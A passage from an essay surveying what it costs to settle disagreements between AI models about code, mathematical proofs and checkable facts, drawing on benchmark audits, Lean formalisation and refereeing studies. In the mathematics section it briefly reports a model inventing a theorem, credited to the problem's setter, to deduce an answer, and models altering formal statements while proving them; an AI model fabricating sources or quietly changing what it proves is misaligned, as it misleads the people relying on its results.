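| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 12.1 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 4.4 |

CONTRA's F1 score, which combines the first two columns, was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. Even so, more than half of its questions were unnecessary, and it missed more than 60% of the needed ones. The comparison measures how well each method finds questions, so it doesn't show how much more often the final programs were right.

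Repeated samples from one model often share a single reading of the task. Mitsui cites Richter and Papadakis, who found that models consistently misread 3% of tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and 18 to 32% in LiveCodeBench, a harder set. Using different models helps. In another study that Mitsui cites, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, two programs from the same model gave different outputs on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for two programs from different models.

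Mitsui's own method creates disagreements deliberately. A model lists the points a request leaves open, and for each point writes two throwaway programs that differ only on that point. The method keeps an input only if the two programs give different outputs when run on it. A person chooses between the two outputs, and the method stores the point, the input and the choice together as a "decision pin". On 40 tasks, each with one open point planted in it, the method found such an input for 92.5%. The finished pin captured the intended decision in 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another.

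### Tests that miss the fault

Most of the work in settling a disagreement about code is writing the test suite. Models can now do this too, so if their tests were reliable, settling these disagreements would take almost no work, as is often assumed.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) ran tests on 6,066 faulty programs written by five models. In their terms, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different output from a correct one. It detects the fault only if it also expects the right output, so that the faulty program fails the test. Test suites written by models triggered about a third of the faults and detected 1 to 2%.

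In the rounding example, a test can use the right input and still miss the fault. A model that sees a function return 2 for 2.5 may write a test that expects 2, and the function will pass even if the school wanted 3. To counter this, Hamidi and colleagues hid the faulty code, gave the models inputs known to trigger the fault, and asked them to work out the expected outputs from the task description. The detection rate rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best of twenty combinations of model and task set, but stayed below 10% in most. Even when given inputs that would reveal the fault, the models usually failed to supply the right output.

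These faults were unusually hard to catch. The researchers started with 73,785 faulty programs, removed 43,272 that were easy to catch, and then kept only the hardest fault for each task and model. The models were also small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the leading systems of late 2026 may well write better tests. The results are therefore compatible with most coding errors being easy to expose. They suggest that errors that survive a first round of testing take much more work to expose, because someone has to determine the correct output by hand.

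### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also fail a correct program. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests taken from the original human fix, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes them all. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

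OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the full set because the audit selected problems that a strong model had trouble solving.

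In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three bugs.

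If two models disagree on a problem like the diagram tool, the tests may favour the one that uses the expected name. A model may use that name by chance or because its training data included the original fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The auditors found some tests that were too strict and others that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review marked 200.

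A test result that costs a fraction of a cent may therefore depend on thousands of expert reviews and still be wrong. Ordinary software teams can seldom afford six reviewers per test, so their tests are probably weaker than the ones in these benchmarks.

### Letting the programs vote

When there are no tests and nobody to ask, a majority vote among the programs can settle the disagreement. In its last step, the method of He and colleagues sorts the programs into two groups by how they behave and returns the program at the centre of the larger group. If seven of ten programs round 2.5 up, the school gets a function that rounds up. The vote takes almost no extra work, but its reliability depends on the programs not making the same mistakes.

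Long before language models, engineers studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system acts on the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers who worked from the same specification for a missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

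In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, kept the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

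Failing programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they came from different agent systems, as 87 of 158 such pairs did. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough to contain them. The faulty programs therefore wrongly return "no" for a radius of 6.

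Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures made up more than half of the total. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

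*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a broader study of 12 models and 224 contest-style problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%.

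Majority votes among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote got only 24% of the possible gain. Pairs of stronger models had the most dissimilar failures, while weaker models tended to fail alike. The models in the study were mostly small or old, so the failures of today's leading models may overlap less, but that would need to be measured.

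Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, and even unrelated programs will fail together on a hard one. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on the vote gets the wrong output. Disagreement-based routing works somewhat better than these figures suggest, because both studies count two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ, and different outputs would still send the case to a judge. The dangerous cases are those like the circle, where the programs give the same wrong answer, as models also do outside code.

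### Passing the tests and getting merged

A program may give the right output on every input and still be code that nobody wants in their project. In open-source software, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it or send it back.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' verdicts with test results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem and others broke something else, but many failed on code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

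METR also tested how reliable the maintainers' verdicts are by slipping in 47 human-written changes that these projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which METR's estimate of one half already takes into account. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to disagree mostly about finishing touches. Still, if two models propose different changes and one maintainer prefers the first, another maintainer might well prefer the second.

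METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier METR study tested one model, used METR's own staff as reviewers, and looked at changes averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 here, so the two studies can't show a trend.

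Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to automate the maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote the grading criteria for their own projects. Tests check behaviour, and other automatic checks cover style and whether a change touches files it should leave alone. A language model judges readability against written instructions. Another model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, so that a correct solution isn't penalised for an unexpected function name. Cognition reports that the benchmark's false positive rate, which measures how often it wrongly accepts solutions, is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro.

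Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. At $100 an hour, that is at least $4,000 per task, or $4 per verdict if the task is used to judge 1,000 attempts by different models. A team with only one disagreement to settle would do better to ask the maintainer directly.

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer treats as essential. Stronger models have come out since and may do considerably better.

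### What running the code leaves open

For some disagreements about code, no input makes the two versions produce different output. One FrontierCode task was to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the screen, and to use it for every warning in the project. The maintainer wanted a warning of several lines to be printed with one call to the function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Both versions put the same text on the screen, so running them won't reveal the difference. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, Claude's version will send the first line to the file and leave the rest on the screen.

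Disagreements about maintainability depend on changes that nobody has made yet, and disagreements about design often do too. Whether a shop should keep its customers' addresses in one table or two may make no difference today but a large one in three years, when it starts delivering abroad. An experienced engineer can predict the outcome after an hour's review, but waiting to find out takes years, and by then the shop will have built only one of the two designs.

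Even thorough testing may not reveal a disagreement about security, because the programs may differ in something other than their output. For example, two password checks can accept and reject exactly the same passwords, but if one compares the characters in order and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker can then work out the password piece by piece by timing the replies. A tester who compares only outputs will conclude that the two programs are equivalent, though one who compares running times may notice the difference.

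Disagreements about unstated intent, like the one over 2.5, are quick to settle if the owner is available and has a preference. They cause more trouble when nobody notices them. Mitsui had models write 600 test suites for unclear requests, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that distinguished the competing readings. Both of the school's functions would pass a suite like that, so the choice between them would depend on which model the school happened to use.

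Once the school has answered, it can store the answer as a test and apply it to every later program with almost no extra work. Mitsui used decision pins this way to check 703 independently written programs, and the verdicts matched the benchmark's on 96 to 97% of them. But a stored answer settles only the point it covers. If the school records that 2.5 becomes 3 and later starts reporting marks to one decimal place, it hasn't said how to round 2.25, and two models may disagree again. When Mitsui instead gave models such decisions as written rules, every failure to comply came from a model's own interpretation of how far a rule applied.

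## Disagreements about mathematics, with and without a proof checker

A computer can check whether two rounding functions agree by comparing them on all 31 marks. Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so settling a disagreement about one takes either a proof or a counterexample, such as n = 40 for the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions haven't been published yet. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four systems did on ten of them. One problem involves a set of coins that all land heads with the same probability p and whose weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p, with probability at least p, however the weight is distributed among the coins.

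The work needed to settle a claim about this problem depends on p. For p = 0.4, a calculator is enough. With three coins of equal weight, at least two have to land heads to reach a total of 0.4. The probability of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 doesn't work.

The systems disagreed about 2/7. Momus, from Princeton, answered that only 0 and fractions of the form 1/k work, which excludes 2/7. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, gave a proof that covers 2/7. Three referees read it and judged the mathematics correct.

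The systems also disagreed about 0.3. Momus's answer excludes it, while two other systems accepted every value up to 1/3, using steps that the referees rejected. The mathematicians who set the problem had a proof only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that a proof for every value up to 1/3 may be as hard as proving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. The experts therefore left the disagreement about 0.3 unresolved.

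### What a proof checker verifies

Lean requires the claim and the proof to be written in its formal language, and it accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved.

The length of a machine-checked proof hardly matters to the person relying on it. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, used language models to translate papers on economics and computation into Lean, 20 of them completely and four in part. The translations total 986,391 lines. A reader who trusts Lean needs to study only each paper's definitions and theorems, which Garg's workflow collects in one short file. Garg contrasts this with asking a model to look for mistakes, where finding no error does not prove that there is none.

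Lean settles a formal claim when it accepts a proof, but the claim may still be true if Lean rejects one. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. The task was to prove that a whole number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote five proofs by contradiction, and Lean rejected all five at the step meant to show that the cube root is below 4. The VERITAS system gave the model back the lines before that step, which Lean had accepted, along with the error message. The model then found another argument for the step, and Lean accepted the proof.

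A proof checker can settle a disagreement only once someone has a formal proof for one side. Showing that a claim is false takes a formal proof of its negation, for example by a counterexample. If nobody finds a proof for either side, the question stays open despite the money spent on the search.

Failed attempts raise the cost of a verdict, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two conjectures (3%), and the other four models succeeded on none. If Astra used its full budget, each verdict cost about $10,000. Everyday disputes should be much cheaper to settle, because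 Bloom chose these problems for their interest and difficulty. Newer models may also do better.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose two models disagree about whether a − b + b = a for all whole numbers a and b from zero up. It does in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Lean would therefore accept a formal proof that the identity fails for a = 3 and b = 5. The proof would be correct but would give the wrong answer to the original question. Stating the claim for integers, which include negative numbers, avoids the problem.

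Garg considers this translation the step where formalisation errors are most common. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system with several safeguards against these errors. When a paper uses a concept that Lean's library lacks, Theo writes a definition and then tries to prove well-known facts about it. If it can't, the definition is probably wrong or awkward to use. In the subtraction example, a − b + b = a would be a good fact to try.

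Theo also has models translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original English statement. Other checks compare the Lean code with the English directly. Theo runs each kind of check with two different models, and it first strips comments from the code because a comment describing what the code should do could mislead the model judging it. A model may also change a statement while trying to prove it, so Theo restores the original formal statement before running Lean. Since most of these safeguards depend on models' judgement, human experts also checked the finished translations.

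Lean also accepts whatever the user declares as an axiom. Proving every result that a paper cites would often be too much work, so Theo can enter results from earlier papers as axioms, each linked to its citation. Five of the seven research papers that Theo formalised needed such axioms.

Someone still has to check that the cited papers contain those results. In a First Proof problem on maps between four-dimensional rectangles, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and easily deduced the answer from it. The theorem was essentially the claim to be proved. If someone had entered it in Lean as an axiom, Lean would have accepted the proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a suspicious reader could find this one quickly, but they would have to open the cited paper to see that it was invented.

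### The price of a formal proof

The cost of a formal proof depends heavily on how hard the problem is and whether the statement is already in Lean.

| Source | Task | Starting point | Cost of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 244 competition problems | Statements in Lean | $1.44, or 0.6 cents per problem |
| Acharya and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | The same 244 problems | Statements in Lean | $2.25, or 0.9 cents per problem |
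| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | 32 problems from the Putnam, a university competition | Statements in Lean | About $5 per problem |
| Garg | One research paper | Ordinary mathematical prose | A week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $50 |

The two models in the VERITAS test proved 212 and 202 of the 244 theorems, at 0.7 and 1.1 cents per finished proof. Both models are cheap, and five quick attempts were enough for most of the theorems. Theo cost far more per problem but proved all 32 in its sample. The subscription figures may understate the cost, because a subscription can be much cheaper than buying the same tokens at list price.

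For that money, a formal proof can also reveal mistakes that human reviewers missed. Five of Theo's research papers came from the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and Theo found a gap in a proof published in one of them.

These prices exclude the time people spend checking the formal statements. If a specialist charging $100 an hour needs three hours to compare a paper's theorems with their Lean versions, that would add $300 to a model bill of about $50. Garg doesn't give such a figure, but notes that the shortage of contributors who can read Lean limits this step.

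Most of this effort goes into setup. Once a paper has a formal proof and someone has checked its statements, anyone who doubts the result can rerun Lean with almost no effort. Shared definitions further reduce the work per paper, since one definition of an auction can be used in many papers. Garg lets models write these definitions and doesn't have people validate them. Another team has built a separate library, also called EconCSLib, in which a Lean expert encodes the main definitions and statements. That takes more expert time, but later users get definitions that a person has already checked.

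### When the printed theorem is false

Sometimes the formal statement is hard to check because the original is ambiguous. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that asks the author whenever a statement's meaning is unclear from the text. Its developers used it on three of their own papers. In one, about the effects of treatments in extreme events, five of the seven results didn't hold as printed. The tool also had to spell out 94 readings that the paper had left implicit. The authors had to decide four more points, such as whether a constant may depend on the sample size.

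One of the faulty results was a formula for the size of the treatment effect. The tool's reviewing agent constructed a case that met the paper's conditions, where the formula gave 1.5 but the true effect was 0.75. The proof needed conditions that the paper hadn't stated. The authors added them, accepted weaker versions of some other results, and produced Lean proofs of all seven.

If one model had called this formula correct and another had called it wrong, the first would have been right about the formula the authors meant and the second about the one they printed. A proof checker can verify either claim, but it can't determine which formula the models should be judging. As with the school's rounding rule, whoever owns the statement decides that.

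### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

When nobody has a formal proof, settling a disagreement depends on expert readers. First Proof's second batch shows roughly how much work that takes. The four systems had up to 24 hours each and produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical failure on one problem. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

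A referee could rate a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If a solution contained an error, the choice between minor and major revisions depended on whether the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without further review. The editors then gave each solution a single verdict. Seventeen of the 39 passed, meaning they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

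ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten answers for $117, or about $12 each, and five of them passed. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. At $100 an hour, checking a solution would cost about $1,200, a hundred times as much as ChatGPT's answer. The gap was smaller for the most expensive system, from UCLA, which spent about $480 per answer. First Proof gave its referees only modest research funding, so it probably paid less than this estimate.

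The meeting also saved a lot of time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that a proof usually takes half a year or more to review. The first batch, in February 2026, relied on informal online discussion, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that even some correct solutions in the second batch took a mathematician hours to decipher.

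The proofs were hard to check partly because the systems tended to spell out routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones. One problem asked whether a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does, but its proof cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere, and the difficulty of the problem lay entirely in the exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. A less qualified referee would have cost less but might have accepted the proof.

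The referees rarely disagreed with one another. The editors' summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 solutions, and the referees agreed on 22 of these. Neither of the two disagreements affected whether the solution passed. In one, a referee rated the solution flawless and another thought it needed minor revisions, both of which counted as passing. In the other, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection, which both counted as failing.

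This record is probably better than referees would manage elsewhere. These referees had to reach their own verdicts, but they could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. The reports also compare the AI solutions with human solutions, which an open question wouldn't have. The other 15 solutions may also include more borderline cases. Scientific American gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers were on the border of passing.

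### Cheaper answers, equally expensive checks

By October 2026, the price of answers had fallen sharply. First Proof (2026) reports that in its third batch, GPT-6 Astra answered ten new problems for $36, or $3.60 each, and solved seven. ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888, compared with about $3,200 for the second batch. But thirty reviewers again had to meet for two days to check the answers, this time at Carnegie Mellon University.

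The third batch also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage systems not to answer when they couldn't solve a problem. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Two or three referees would have had to read each answer it withheld.

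First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Its chart gives the referees' average scores, which don't show how often the referees disagreed.

Grading takes less work if the right answer is known. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of another system on the same ten problems, in which a second language model compared the results with the published answers. This check requires no referees, but it doesn't review the proofs. ChatGPT's solution to the problem about the random process could have passed it, because only the proof was wrong.

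### Models as referees

If models could judge the proofs themselves, most of the cost of refereeing would disappear. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested whether they can, using 1,000 attempted solutions to Olympiad-style problems, which are hard competition problems for school pupils. Each attempt came with a reference solution and a human expert's grade from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass.

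On a sample of 200 attempts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the human's pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, at 0.16 cents per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it 85.5% of the time, at 16 cents per attempt. The human failed 71.5% of the attempts, so a grader that failed every attempt would have matched 71.5% of the time, which makes both results less impressive. GPT-OSS-120B's result varied between about 83% and 88% when Grayzel repeated the test, so its small lead is weak evidence that it grades better than Claude.

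Grayzel then combined three cheap models and passed an attempt only if all three passed it. This rule agreed with the human grader on 879 of the 1,000 attempts, but the human had failed about one in seven of the attempts that the rule passed.

That left 121 conflicts between the models and the human. Grayzel gave 40 of them to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the cheap models in 18 cases, or 45%, and with the human in 22. With so few cases, this is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

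The conflicts were often about standards, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger model can give its opinion on that, but the answer depends on the competition's rules. The grading scale caused many other conflicts. The models were told to award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so a model that judged an attempt mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6. Of the 45 attempts that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5.

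These results don't show that models can replace First Proof's referees. Olympiad problems are much easier than research problems, and the models had a reference solution to compare with. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap models without a reference were about 10% less accurate than the leading ones. Even a good reference can be of limited use in research. ProofCouncil solved the problem about the random process differently from the human authors, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. A judge that relied on similarity to the human solution might have rejected it.

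Models may be more useful for finding possible errors than for making the final decision about whether a proof is correct. One system, OSVerify, reviews proofs in ordinary language and passes only audited findings to human experts.

### What experts still check after Lean

Formal proofs reduce experts' work but don't eliminate it. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. They estimated the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. About 156 of the results, or 42%, came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, three of the 372 proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

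If an expert needs an hour to compare one formal statement with the original problem, checking the 156 results with Lean proofs would take 156 hours. Refereeing the other 216 at First Proof's rate of 12 hours per solution would take about 2,600 hours.

Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. Richard Schwartz set a problem about Möbius bands in First Proof's second batch. ProofCouncil's solution followed one of his papers line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author outright for this. In the third batch, reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

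A formal version of the Möbius proof could have passed Lean with the same omission. The omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of two models is right about a theorem, but a journal deciding whether to publish the proof would still need a referee who knows Schwartz's paper.

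## Disagreements about facts that can be looked up

Whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan depends on a rule, so a disagreement about it has to be settled by finding the rule in writing rather than by proof. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) includes this question among 85 taken from misleading information on Japanese social media. One model answered that calling an ambulance normally costs money, but the checkers found a page that settles the question by stating that users pay nothing.

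### Four steps

To look something up, a checker isolates the claim, finds a source, judges whether the source supports the claim, and judges whether the source deserves trust.

Isolating a claim takes very little compute. Niwa and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B, split each answer into statements that a checker could verify separately. The model also filled in missing context, because a checker can't look up "It became the capital in 1869" without knowing that "it" is Tokyo. This step can still go wrong. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared claims that two systems had extracted from the same texts and preferred those from the older system, SAFE, in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

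Searching also takes little effort, but picking the right page from the results takes judgement. Niwa and colleagues' searches produced 10,011 pages, and the annotators relied on 667 of them. People also miss evidence. In *FEVER* (2018), an early collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, ordinary annotators found 72% of the evidence that experts without a time limit found. Models differ most in selecting evidence. The weakest of the six that Niwa and colleagues tested scored 0.69 out of 1 when given the deciding passage, and 0.46 when it had to choose among up to ten pages. GPT-5.1 fell only from 0.77 to 0.70.

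Judging support means reading the passage closely. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, with a link to a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so a checker who only confirms that the topic matches would accept a false claim. People judge support fairly reliably when the claim is simple. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passages behind 50 of their verdicts, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94% of the claims.

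Much of the work of judging sources can be done in advance. Niwa and colleagues listed 1,397 web domains, such as those of government offices, newspapers and listed companies, and ignored all others. Once such a list exists, applying it is automatic. But an answer that cites good sources can still contain false claims. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put about 3,100 questions on politics and current events to four models. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources on average, yet an automated judge found at least one false claim in 41% of its answers. GPT-5.5 cited somewhat weaker sources, but the judge found false claims in only 9% of its answers.

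### What a lookup costs

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators to judge it separately. Each judgment took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, which is what a user who needs only one opinion would pay. These figures cover only reading and judging, because software had already collected the candidate pages.

Models can do similar work for far less. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label about 34,100 claims for roughly $50, or 0.15 cents per claim for both labels. That is about a five-thousandth of $7.50, but the task was easier. Each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer, and the claims were fragments of short answers. People were also quick at this task, labeling about 350 claims an hour, which would come to 14 cents per claim at the $50 an hour that Niwa and colleagues paid.

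The $50 also didn't pay for settling any disagreements. If the two models differed on even one claim in an answer, Dentan and colleagues dropped the whole answer. They lost about a quarter of the answers this way.

Claims from long research reports are much more expensive to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads the whole report, searches for relevant papers and looks up details in each one. Running on GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim and was right 83% of the time. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim and the accuracy to 76%. The people who supplied the reference verdicts spent over 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

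| Who checks | What they start from | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two models (Dentan and colleagues) | The right Wikipedia page | 0.15 cents |
| An agent, ten claims at a time (Huang and colleagues) | A research report and web search | 21 cents |
| The same agent, one claim at a time | A research report and web search | $1.16 |
| Three annotators (Niwa and colleagues) | Up to ten candidate pages | $7.50 |
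| Mostly PhD-level specialists (Huang and colleagues) | A research report and, in later rounds, an agent's reasoning | About $42, at $100 an hour |

### SAFE and its successors

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues, introduced SAFE, a method that is an important part of the case for replacing human checkers with models. SAFE splits an answer into single facts, runs several Google searches for each, and has a model judge from the results whether the fact holds. It cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human annotators, and agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76.

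This comparison favored SAFE. The annotators had to work from preselected Wikipedia pages, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out, while SAFE could search the web. Because the recheck covered only disagreements, it couldn't reveal mistakes that SAFE and the annotators shared.

The 2025 paper compared SAFE with the majority view of three people who had full internet access. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of facts but cost $0.49 and took almost half an hour per answer. A simpler method agreed on 89.3% for less than a seventh of the cost. It ran one search per fact, while SAFE ran five, which often returned the same results.

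SAFE did much worse on Huang and colleagues' research reports, where its accuracy was 56%. It accepted only 41% of the claims that the literature supports, because the evidence is usually spread over a whole paper and a search snippet seldom shows it.

One passage is enough to confirm a claim, but a failed search may only mean that the checker looked in the wrong place, so "unsupported" labels tend to be less reliable than "supported" ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels that VeriScore's method produced, but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. (These figures exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.) There was no such gap for labels based on Wikipedia, where they confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels and 78% of the "unsupported" ones.

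On the social network X, users asked the chatbots Grok and Perplexity for about 1.67 million fact-checks in eight months of 2025, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared the two on 600 posts and found that here, too, rejections caused more disagreement: Perplexity disputed Grok's "false" verdicts more often than its "true" ones. If one model confirms a claim and another rejects it, a sensible first step is therefore to give the model that rejected it the source the other one found, which takes almost no effort and may settle the disagreement.

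### Claims that split the judges

Average accuracy overstates how well checkers settle disagreements, because it includes many easy claims. Leung and colleagues examined the disputed claims separately. They planted errors in a report with 624 citations and asked six models whether each cited source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. The models agreed on 870 of the resulting 1,248 decisions. A human reviewer confirmed those and then decided the other 378.

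On the split cases, individual models matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support. A coin toss would match about half the time, so letting one of these models settle a disagreement about support would gain little. Accuracy is low partly because of how the cases were selected. When six models split on a yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed five in six, though even the best model on support fell well below that.

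A more expensive model would not have easily solved the problem. In Leung and colleagues' main comparison of eight models, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but their accuracy on support was statistically indistinguishable.

Most of the splits, 263 of the 378, concerned relevance, and many came from the wording of the instructions, which made relevance depend both on whether a source was on the right topic and on whether it provided supporting information. A source like the calculus textbook, which covers the topic but contradicts the claim, meets only the first condition. Better instructions could have prevented many of these disagreements, and nobody would have had to read a source to settle them.

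### Reading the same evidence again

If a model is unreliable on disputed claims, the obvious remedies are to ask several times or to use a larger model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Every model received the same evidence for each claim, mixed with passages about other claims. No model could search, so the results depend only on judgement. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

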